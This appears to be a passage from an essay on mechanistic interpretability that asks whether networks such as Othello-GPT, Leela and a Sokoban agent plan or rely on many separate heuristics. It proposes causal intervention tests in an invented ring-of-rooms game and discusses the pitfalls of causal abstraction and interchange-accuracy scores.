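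A researcher who found one of these checks in a network might well call it a heuristic. Removing the second check would cause errors only when the units add up to at least 10 and the tens to exactly 9, which happens in 4.5% of three-digit additions. In most other cases where the second check succeeds, the first would supply the carry anyway. The damage would be narrow and partly hidden by backups, even though the checks together make up column addition.

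Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, can describe the difference. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple operations that accepts inputs of one length. (In interpretability, the word means part of a trained network.) Adding numbers of any length therefore requires a family of circuits, one for each length. The family is uniform if a single program can produce the circuit for any length. The carry checks are uniform because the program only has to list, for each column, every column to its right where a carry could start.

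The circuits in a non-uniform family need not have anything in common. The circuit for inputs of length n could store one bit that records whether the nth computer program ever stops running, although no single program can work this out for every n. Such a family gives correct answers without any general method for finding them.

This distinction suggests asking whether Othello-GPT's local rules are complete and accurate, rather than whether it has many of them. All 960 possible patterns for legal moves follow from Othello's single rule about trapping discs. The network has to repeat this check for different squares because its feed-forward layers can't apply one neuron across the whole board. A complete and accurate set of pattern neurons would therefore be an algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

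However, uniformity doesn't apply directly to a trained network, which is a single circuit of a fixed size. Some program can always generate a single circuit, if only by printing every connection. It is more useful to measure how much shorter the generating rule is than the network, and how accurately it predicts the network's parts. Training adjusts the neurons without storing the rule, so it may produce a good check for one square and a poor one for its mirror image. Such gaps would be evidence against a single generating rule.

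Parallel computation also doesn't explain every local rule. Othello-GPT's rule about A4, for example, is sometimes wrong, and an exact parallel algorithm wouldn't need such a rule. The network could still follow a short approximate procedure in which later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, but researchers would have to find that procedure before claiming that it generates the rules.

### Heuristics inside a search

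Search programs depend on heuristics because they can't follow every line of play to the end. If each side has 30 legal moves, there are 27,000 ways to play the next three moves. A program that considers only the five most promising moves at each turn has 125 lines to examine. It uses heuristics to choose those moves and other heuristics to evaluate the positions where it stops.

A simple heuristic for evaluating a chess position is to add up the point values of each side's pieces. A queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, although a player with fewer points can still win. Suppose White can either use the queen to capture a pawn that another pawn protects, or make a quiet move that leaves the totals unchanged.

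| Where the program counts | Capture the pawn | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Right after White's move | +1 | 0 |
| After Black's best reply | −8 | 0 |

The first program takes the pawn and loses its queen, while the second makes the quiet move. Both use the same heuristic, and removing it would damage both, so a researcher couldn't find out which program searches by ablating only the heuristic. Only the second program applies the heuristic to a position that isn't on the board yet. This requires a transition model that produces the position and a step that uses the resulting evaluation to choose between the two moves.

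The full Leela engine uses search to generate future positions and its network to evaluate them, so it would still plan even if the network were only a bag of heuristics. A single network could also combine the two, with some parts generating future states and others applying learned rules to them.

This argument shows that heuristics are compatible with planning, but not that any particular network plans. Someone who claims that a network searches still has to find the parts that represent later states and the comparison that uses them. The distinction Hubinger and colleagues drew between search and a network of tuned heuristics also still holds, because by a network of tuned heuristics they meant one that does no search.

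### Stored answers and stored predictions

The last argument is that some methods fit neither side of the contrast. The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations is a case of amortised planning, because Stockfish did the search before the network had to choose a move. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a similar but extreme case, a huge lookup table whose programmer has already put the real computation into the code.

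A network trained to reproduce the results of a search does amortised planning, however it stores those results. It might have a separate rule for each kind of position, or it might have learned general features that make good moves easy to recognise. The term "bag of heuristics" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and calling the network a planner would obscure when the search took place.

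The successor representation mixes the two sides differently. Peter Dayan introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). Instead of storing only how good each action is, the learner stores which states it expects to reach afterwards. For a starting point s and a later state s′, the stored number is

M(s, s′) = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …

P₀ is the probability of being in s′ immediately, P₁ the probability one step later, and so on, assuming the learner behaves as usual. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. To evaluate s, the learner multiplies each M(s, s′) by the reward in s′ and adds up the results.

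A longer version of the door game shows what this allows. The left door leads to a kitchen and then a garden with four coins. The right door leads to a study and then an attic with six coins. If γ is 0.5, the table contains these predictions:

| Action | Kitchen | Garden | Study | Attic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |

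The learner goes right. If it then finds out that the garden holds ten coins, the value of going left rises to 5 and the learner switches to left at once. A learner that had stored only the values 2 and 3 would keep going right until it tried the left door again. In this case, the successor representation behaves like a planner.

Now suppose the garden has four coins again, but someone has rebuilt the house so that the kitchen leads to the attic and the study leads to the garden. The learner discovers this by starting walks in the kitchen and in the study. A planner that stores single steps can combine "left leads to the kitchen" with "the kitchen leads to the attic", and goes left for the six coins. The simple successor learner updates its row for "go left" only when it uses the left door, so that row still contains the garden, and the learner goes right and gets four coins.

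A learner that uses the successor representation can therefore represent consequences and compare alternatives, but it can't recombine single steps when they change. A defender of the contrast between heuristics and planning could call the representation a cached result of planning, and a critic could call it a plan without search. We can't predict both results from either label, but we can from a description of what the learner stores.

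Researchers who study learning in people and animals have a similar dispute. Model-free learning stores the value of actions from past rewards, while model-based learning uses a transition model to work out the consequences of actions. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Collins and Cockburn argue that researchers have matched these algorithms too confidently to two systems in the mind. They say the division has been useful but can distort researchers' questions, and they recommend studying the components of learning and decision-making instead.

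The Sokoban network is a good reason to take this advice. Its designers trained it with a model-free method, yet it acquired kernels that encode where a push moves a box, so the name of the training method was a poor guide to the mechanism it produced. But the criticism doesn't make the mechanisms equivalent. The door example depends on a difference between a learner that stores single steps and one that stores only their combined results.

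### Equal answers from different causes

Even if so many cases are mixed, there is a strong argument against dropping the question of mechanism and describing networks only by what they do. The philosopher Ned Block gives it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He considers the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and must tell which is which. He then imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

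Block concludes that this machine isn't intelligent, although it would respond as an intelligent person would to anything the judge might type. His general view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour, not from the nature of its inner processes.

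The debate about planning depends only on the weaker point that two systems can give the same answers for very different reasons, not on who is right about intelligence. In the door game, a table of stored answers and a program that compares the coins would give the same answers. If the game later allowed ten coins, the program could handle the new lines, but the table would have no entries for them.

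Block doesn't think every internal difference matters. He also imagines Martians who behave as humans do but whose minds work differently, as if an engineer had made different but reasonable design choices. Denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism. Clock and Pizza are similar, because both compute the sum but in different ways. The lookup machine, by contrast, computes nothing about the topic of the conversation. A useful account of planning should likewise count many designs as planning, but not every system that gives the right answers.

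Block's machine would be too large to build. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the resources such a table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a table for ten turns would need 10³⁰ entries for the last turn alone. A network of ordinary size that handles a huge range of inputs can't store a separate answer for each one.

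Like success on new inputs, this is evidence against memorisation but not against a bag of heuristics. Researchers need more specific questions than "Does it plan?" to tell a general procedure from a large set of partial rules.

### Five questions in place of one

Five separate questions can replace the single contrast:

- Does the network reuse the same parts across contexts?
- Does it represent the consequences of its possible actions?
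- Does it compare the consequences of several alternatives?
- Does its choice depend on that comparison?
- How short is the shortest accurate description of the mechanism?

Nearly every network in this debate scores its possible outputs and favours the highest, but that isn't enough to settle the third question. In a bag of heuristics, the score for "left" may reflect only the patterns present now. To compare consequences, the network must derive its scores from what it predicts would follow each action.

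The fourth question is separate because a network might compare outcomes without using the result to choose an action. Researchers could find two predicted outcomes and a signal for the better one, yet discover that a habit determines the action. Similarly, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

The answers for four simple systems are:

| System | Same parts across contexts | Consequences represented | Alternatives compared | Choice depends on comparison | Short description of the mechanism |
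|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for the door game | No | No | No | No | No, it needs all 864 entries |
| Bag of rules for the door game | Only within each rule's range | No | No | No | Only if a short rule generates the others |
| Successor representation | Yes, for different rewards | Yes, as combined totals | Yes | Yes | A short procedure plus a stored table |
| Search program | Yes | Yes, step by step | Yes | Yes | A short procedure plus its heuristics |

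The last column concerns the mechanism because a description of behaviour alone can't distinguish these systems. The rule "choose the door with more coins" predicts every answer of a perfect lookup table, but it doesn't predict that altering one of the table's 864 entries would change exactly one answer. An accurate description of the mechanism also has to predict what happens when researchers change its parts.

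Researchers can't prove that they have found the shortest description, and someone may later discover a rule that generates an apparently random list. The length also depends on how accurate the description must be. A simple formula might predict 95% of a network's responses to interventions, while the remaining 5% might need hundreds of special cases. Reporting length and accuracy together is therefore more informative than announcing that a network does or doesn't have an algorithm.

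A short description doesn't imply planning either. The twenty remainder detectors have a very short description and use the same procedure for every sum, but they don't represent any future action. A planner might need a long description, because it might have to store thousands of facts about which action leads where. Whether a network has a general procedure is a separate question from whether it plans, but the phrase "bag of heuristics" makes the two easy to confuse.

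Heuristics and planning can still be contrasted in two ways. The first contrast is between rules that each have their own parts and a mechanism that reuses the same parts across many situations. This difference is a matter of degree, and it applies to arithmetic and Othello as well as to planning. The second contrast is between choices that depend on comparing predicted consequences and choices that don't. This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a network plans, and it doesn't depend on how many heuristics the network contains.

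In their strict forms, a bag of heuristics and a unified planner exclude each other as explanations of the same choice, because the rules in a strict bag don't use one another's results, while a planner's evaluation has to use its predictions. But a network may use heuristics for some choices and planning for others, or combine look-ahead with learned preferences in choosing a single move, as Leela seems to do in its forgotten puzzles.

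## Which interventions could tell one planner from many heuristics

Philosophers of language faced a version of this problem. One speaker might know the meaning of each sentence separately, while another works out the meanings from a few principles shared across sentences. If both understand every sentence, their conversation won't reveal this difference. In 1981, Gareth Evans proposed other evidence that could.

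### A hundred sentences and twenty states

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins a name to a predicate, as in "John is bald", so there are 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of what the language's speakers know. The first lists the meaning of each of the 100 sentences. The second has 21 principles: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one stating that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to.

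According to Evans, the theories make different claims about causes. A speaker who uses the principles has 20 internal states, one for each word, and each state helps with ten sentences. A speaker who uses the list has 100 separate states. The first speaker should understand "John is happy" once they have heard both words in other sentences, while the second has to learn it separately. If the first speaker stops understanding "John is bald" through forgetting, disease or injury, they should also tend to stop understanding other sentences about John or about baldness. If they discover that "John" refers to someone else, they should reinterpret all ten sentences about John at once.

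Wright agrees that such findings would be highly significant but doubts that they favour the principles. A list of 100 meanings, plus the hypothesis that a single brain state helps with every sentence about John, would explain them equally well. He also notes that Evans has 21 principles but only 20 states, because the principle that joins names to predicates has no state of its own. And Evans explains knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names, which looks circular.

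The first objection matters little for neural networks. A list whose entries share a cause is no longer a list of independent associations, and researchers want to detect that shared cause. The missing state is a bigger problem. Editing a stored fact can show that a network uses the fact, but it reveals little about the step that combines the fact with others. Researchers studying addition in GPT-J, for example, could swap the representations of numbers but could not isolate the step that adds them.

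### A common cause

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a condition that a neural network could meet or fail. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains that Davies required "causal systematicity", which means that if several input-output pairs share a pattern, one component of the system must help produce all of them. For example, a single component might help produce every answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, however the question is worded. Changing that component should change all of those answers. If the network had memorised each question separately, changing one stored answer would not affect the others.

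This also answers an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's account of grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of many sets of rules guides a speaker when they all fit the speaker's behaviour. Interventions can rule out at least some of the sets that behaviour alone can't.

Davies required inputs with a common meaning to share some property that activates the common component. He thought that networks with distributed representations would fail this requirement, because a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Such a network would then count as no better than a table of memorised answers, even if it handled new sentences well. Budding relaxes the requirement so that the two representations only have to be similar enough to receive the same processing.

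Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model's other answers changed to fit, and it stated that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Another reason for caution is that a strong enough edit could impose "Berlin" on every sentence about the tower even if the original answers came from many separate places in the network. The spread of an edit is evidence of a common cause only if the edit replaces something the network was already using.

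Davies's condition also applies only relative to a pattern. In the door game, the rule about red doors is a common cause of the 96 lines it covers, so a single heuristic meets the condition within its own range. A test for a planner therefore has to include contexts that no single heuristic would cover.

### Five rooms in a ring

A small invented game makes the predictions exact. Five rooms, numbered clockwise, form a ring with a door between each neighbouring pair. A network receives the state of each door (open or closed), a starting room and a different goal room, and outputs "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "no route". There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of start and goal. With all the doors open, the shorter route passes through one or two doors, and the longer route through the remaining four or three.

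Suppose researchers find a place in the network that seems to represent whether the door between rooms 1 and 2 is open. They leave the input as it is, with all the doors open, and edit this place to "shut". If the network works out routes from the represented doors, exactly six answers should reverse:

| Start and goal | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | clockwise, 1 door | anticlockwise, 4 doors |
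| 1 to 3 | clockwise, 2 doors | anticlockwise, 3 doors |
| 5 to 2 | clockwise, 2 doors | anticlockwise, 3 doors |
| 2 to 1 | anticlockwise, 1 door | clockwise, 4 doors |
| 2 to 5 | anticlockwise, 2 doors | clockwise, 3 doors |
| 3 to 1 | anticlockwise, 2 doors | clockwise, 3 doors |

The other 14 answers should stay the same. Editing the network is more informative than shutting the door in the input, because separate rules could each read the input directly and would then ignore the edit.

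If a network stores 20 separate associations, one for each pair, there is no reason to expect these six answers to change together. But a larger list could imitate the planner. Five doors have 2⁵ = 32 possible states, so a complete list needs 32 × 20 = 640 entries. If every entry gets the door's state from the edited place, the edit switches the network from its 20 answers for open doors to its 20 answers for a shut door between rooms 1 and 2, and the same six answers reverse.

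The test therefore needs carefully chosen combinations that were absent from training. Researchers might leave out the routes from room 3 to room 1 and from room 5 to room 2 when the door between rooms 1 and 2 is shut. But a narrow rule could still get the first route right. When only that door is shut, the way to room 1 is clockwise from every other room, so the rule "if door 1–2 is shut and the goal is room 1, go clockwise" would be enough.

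A better test would leave out every state in which doors 1–2 and 4–5 are both shut, which removes 8 of the 32 states, or 160 of the 640 entries. The researchers would then start with door 4–5 shut in the input and edit door 1–2 to "shut". This separates rooms 5 and 1 from rooms 2, 3 and 4, so the answer should change to "no route" for 12 of the 20 pairs and stay the same for the other eight. The incomplete list has no entries for this case, and under the narrow rule, a walker in room 3 would head towards the shut door between 4 and 5.

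### Tests that separate the explanations

We can also use the game to design tests for the other parts of planning. The table contrasts a planner, which works out and compares route lengths, with a set of separate rules.

| Test | A single planner | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one fact and check many contexts | The edit changes 6 answers with all doors open, and 12 if door 4–5 is shut | The edit changes only answers whose rules read that place, and fails in untrained combinations |
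| Edit consequences and their evaluation separately | The two edits combine as the routes require | Each edit pushes its own answers, whatever the other does |
| Move a part's activation to another context | The answer fits the new start and goal | The network repeats the old answer, or nothing changes |
| Change the value of the route not chosen | The choice reverses only if that route becomes the better one | Nothing changes, or every choice shifts in the same way |
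| Limit the steps of computation | Answers that depend on distant doors fail first | Errors don't depend on distance |

The reason for editing evaluation separately comes from Evans. In Wright's account, a rat that got sick after eating something only learns to avoid it, while a person who believes the substance is poisonous can act on that belief in many ways, depending on what they want. They may keep it away from their family, or take small doses to build up resistance. A planner should likewise be able to use the same predictions to serve different preferences.

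Suppose researchers edit the ring network so that it prefers the longer route. With all the doors open, all 20 answers should reverse, but the network's representations of the doors and route lengths should stay the same. If the researchers also edit door 1–2 to "shut", only one route remains for each pair, so the preference no longer matters. The network should then give the answers for a shut door, six of which differ from the original ones. If each edit instead just reversed a fixed set of answers, those six would reverse twice and return to the original, and the other 14 would differ from the original ones.

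Moving an activation between contexts works much like the interchange interventions on arithmetic. The researchers run the network on the route from 4 to 5 with door 1–2 shut, where the answer is "clockwise". They then copy only the represented door state into a run from 1 to 3 with all doors open, whose answer is also "clockwise". After the copy, a planner should answer "anticlockwise", which neither original run produced.

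To test whether the network compares route lengths, researchers could shorten the represented length of the unchosen route by two doors. For neighbouring rooms, that length would fall from four doors to two, still more than the chosen route's one. For rooms two doors apart, it would fall from three to one, less than the chosen route's two. If the network compares lengths, the edit should therefore reverse the ten choices for rooms two doors apart and leave the other ten unchanged. A set of additive rules could also produce this split if its scores happened to match the route lengths. The researchers would need to show separately that the edited part of the network represents a length, for example by checking that it changes when a door shuts.

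Limiting the computation gives weaker evidence. A network that follows routes one door at a time would need one step to detect a shut neighbouring door, which is enough for four of the six reversals. The routes from 3 to 1 and from 5 to 2 would need a second step, because the shut door is one room further on. But a network that checks all the doors in parallel wouldn't show this difference, and heuristics that correct one another over several layers might.

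### How far existing experiments go

The most thorough tests of how a single edit spreads used Othello boards, in a task that involves no planning. In the closest tests on planning, researchers edited routes in Sokoban and rhyme words in Claude, and one change altered other steps of the route or earlier words in the line.

Tests of evaluation are harder to find. The chess experiments disturbed the square of a future move but didn't make that move's outcome look better or worse. The closest thing to a test of the comparison is the Sokoban experiment in which the network chose the longer of two partly built routes.

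In arithmetic, researchers have moved activations between contexts with some success, but the chess studies did not transplant a future move from one position to another. Sokoban researchers have varied how long networks compute, mostly by adding steps. No network in this debate has therefore passed the whole set of tests.

### Repairs and activations that never occur

Ablation, seemingly the simplest test of whether a part matters, can mislead because the rest of the network may compensate. Suppose the ring network stores the state of door 1–2 in two places and uses the second whenever the first is unclear. Removing either copy then leaves all 20 answers correct. Othello-GPT and the Sokoban network both tended to undo researchers' edits. Researchers can edit all the known copies together and check later layers for signs that the edits have been undone.

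Selective damage is also hard to interpret, because removing one of the remainder detectors for modular addition harms only some sums, even though the detectors together form an exact algorithm.

Another problem is that edits can create activations that never occur in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is 1 when door 1–2 is open and 0 when it's shut. Its average over the 32 door states is 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any state of the door. If the answers change after the neuron is set to 0.5, that may only show how the network responds to an unfamiliar value. Setting the neuron to 0 would have the same problem in a network that stores "open" as 5 and "shut" as 3.

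Patching in activations from a real run avoids impossible values at a single place, but the combination of values may still be new. One part of the network may now represent a shut door while another still represents a clear route. Researchers can check for this by comparing the edited run with one in which the input shuts the door. Both the later activations and the final answers should be similar in the two runs. Random edits of the same size are another control, as in the Sokoban experiments. These comparisons can show that an effect is specific, but the effect may still come from a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

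### From neurons to variables

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm rather than one neuron or one fact, and causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its central condition is that a high-level description is correct if intervening on it has the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* notes that researchers have also used the theory to analyse weather patterns and human brains.

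For the ring network, the high-level algorithm might have variables for the five doors, the two route lengths and the choice. The researchers match each variable X to a place in the network. The condition is then

network's answer on b, with the place for X copied from s = algorithm's answer on b, with X copied from s,

where b and s are two inputs. The share of cases in which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

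A variable doesn't have to match a single neuron. Wright made a similar point about speakers, arguing that the principles of a theory of meaning need not correspond one to one to states of the brain. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes distributed alignment search, a common way to find variables spread across several neurons. The method learns a rotation of the activation so that a few of the rotated numbers stand for the variable. Researchers swap those numbers between runs and rotate the result back. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network or the algorithm, to make the swaps give the predicted answers.

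That last step creates a risk, because the search may find a direction that produces the right answers without carrying the variable in ordinary runs. Makelov and co-authors described how this can happen when researchers patch a subspace (a few directions) instead of a whole activation. An invented example with two numbers, u and v, shows the problem:

- u is 1 when door 1–2 is open and −1 when it's shut, but no later part of the network uses it.
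- v is 0 in every ordinary run, but later parts would treat a value of −1 as a sign that the door is shut.

The sum u + v perfectly indicates the state of the door, since it's 1 when the door is open and −1 when it's shut. To patch this sum from "open" to "shut", the researchers subtract 1 from both numbers, which changes (1, 0) into (0, −1). Now v is −1, and the network behaves as if the door were shut. The patch works perfectly, even though the network normally gets the state of the door from somewhere other than u and v.

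Patching the entire activation would expose the mistake. It changes (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the pair found in a real run with the door shut, and doesn't affect the answer. If patching one direction affects the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, that suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one, because the rest of the activation may carry other information that counteracts the patch.

### Maps that do the computation themselves

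Rotations are linear, so they can do only limited computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves what happens if researchers allow any reversible map between activations and variables. Under fairly weak conditions, for any neural network and any algorithm, some such map fits the network to the algorithm. The conditions include that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that leads to it.

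As a rough illustration, suppose every input to the ring network leaves a distinct activation. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the doors, the start and the goal from that activation. The map could also contain the route-finding procedure and produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The experiment would indicate that the network plans, even if only the map computes the route.

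Sutter and colleagues also found the problem in practice. In one task, models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the correct name. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They could also fit the algorithm to trained models too small to do it. But as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map still carries some information about the network.

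Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix for numbers in language models as part of the evidence that some information isn't stored that way. They conclude that researchers have no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Some causal tests are still useful. The edit to door 1–2 tests a prediction about a place chosen in advance, and a researcher who fits no further map to the results has little room for this kind of cheating.

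Where a map is needed, running the same search for it on an untrained network is a good control. If the algorithm fits that network just as well, the score is not evidence of what training produced.

### Which edits the score covers

An accuracy score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose researchers edit door 1–2 to "shut" for all 20 pairs and count how many answers match the planner's. An edit that does nothing scores 70%, because 14 answers should stay the same. A network with the rule "turn away from a shut door next to you" scores 90%, because it fails only on the routes from 3 to 1 and from 5 to 2, the two that require it to consider a door beyond the next room.

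The bucketing study by Li and colleagues offers a way to find such patterns. They trained a GPT-2 model to decide whether a statement of the form "(A and B) or C" is true. One place in the model seemed to hold the answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. They then grouped inputs that could be swapped in both directions with the predicted results. In one group, A and B were almost never both true, so the answer depended only on C. Interventions at that place worked well within each group but not between groups, which showed that the hypothesized algorithm was missing the intermediate step "A and B". When they added that step and repeated the procedure, they recovered the rest of the algorithm.

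Almost any hypothesis will work on some inputs, so looking for inputs on which it works can be misleading. The researchers guard against this by training a classifier to predict whether the hypothesis will work on a new input. In the ring game, the same approach would separate the two failed routes from the other 18. It could reveal that the network responds to neighbouring doors but not to doors further along the route.

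*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the remaining uncertainty. A score is an average over a chosen range of inputs and interventions, so its meaning depends on that choice. For the same network, testing only the six routes that should reverse would lower the score of the edit that does nothing from 70% to 0, and the score of the rule about neighbouring doors from 90% to 67%.

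Asiaee also provides ways to calculate margins of error. If researchers fix the number of tests n in advance and draw them independently, a simple 95% margin is

√(ln 40 / 2n).

For 200 tests, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. The units-digit swaps for addition in Llama 3 8B succeeded in 51% of 200 prompt pairs, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 61% if the pairs meet these conditions. Choosing the best of seven cut-offs, as that study did, adds uncertainty. If researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it, the simplest valid margin for 200 tests almost doubles, to 19 points. A more refined method that Asiaee tested reached the same certainty with 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

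These margins account only for random variation. They can't correct for an edit that activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use, because the researchers would still measure that pathway's effect very precisely.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to name it. They produce variants of each network that differ only in parts unrelated to the task. If the algorithm is the same, a network's internal representations should be about as similar to those of the other network's variants as to those of its own.

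They tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of the methods sorted the list and two counted its elements. The score for sharing a method averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Researchers could run a similar experiment on planning by building one ring network that compares routes and another that uses rules, then seeing which one a trained network resembles. The experiment would depend on identifying the irrelevant parts correctly, so it would have the same problems as ablation. The trained network might also resemble neither.

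### What a pattern of results can rule out

Sun and Toneva point out that a network can match a proposed algorithm without using it. Likewise, some mechanism other than a planner can usually pass any single test in the ring game. The table compares several mechanisms on three edits by the number of answers that change as they should.

| Mechanism | Shut door 1–2, others open (6 expected) | Shut door 1–2 with door 4–5 already shut (12 expected) | Shorten the unchosen route by two doors (10 expected) |
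|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate associations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn away from a shut door next to you | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| List of 640 answers, minus those with both doors shut | 6 | no entries | 0 |
| Stored direction for each pair, plus a check for shut doors both ways | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Planner that compares route lengths | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The most instructive rival to the planner is a stored direction with a check for shut doors. It represents whether each route is open, so it has a form of look-ahead, and it handles combinations of doors that were not in training. If researchers reversed all its stored directions, it would also pass the combined test of doors and preference. Only the edit to route length distinguishes it from a planner, because it never compares lengths.

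A single result can rule out a precise hypothesis. If the edit to door 1–2 reverses all six routes and does so in untrained contexts, the answers don't come from 20 independent associations. If it reverses only four, the edited location isn't the source of the door information for all 20 answers. But the second result doesn't refute planning in general, since the network may also store the door's state elsewhere or repair the edit. No single result could establish planning either, because planning requires several connected parts and each test covers only some of them.

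The case for a planner would be strong if the predictions held across all the edits in one network, in contexts that researchers had kept out of training, and with the controls for repairs and unused pathways. The number of successes matters less than whether each test rules out an explanation that the others did not. Fifty more edits to door 1–2 would narrow the margin of error but would not rule out stored directions as the explanation.

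A network may pass the tests of consequences but fail the tests of comparison. Such a network looks ahead without planning in the demanding sense. The Sokoban network is similar, because it chooses between routes without comparing their lengths.
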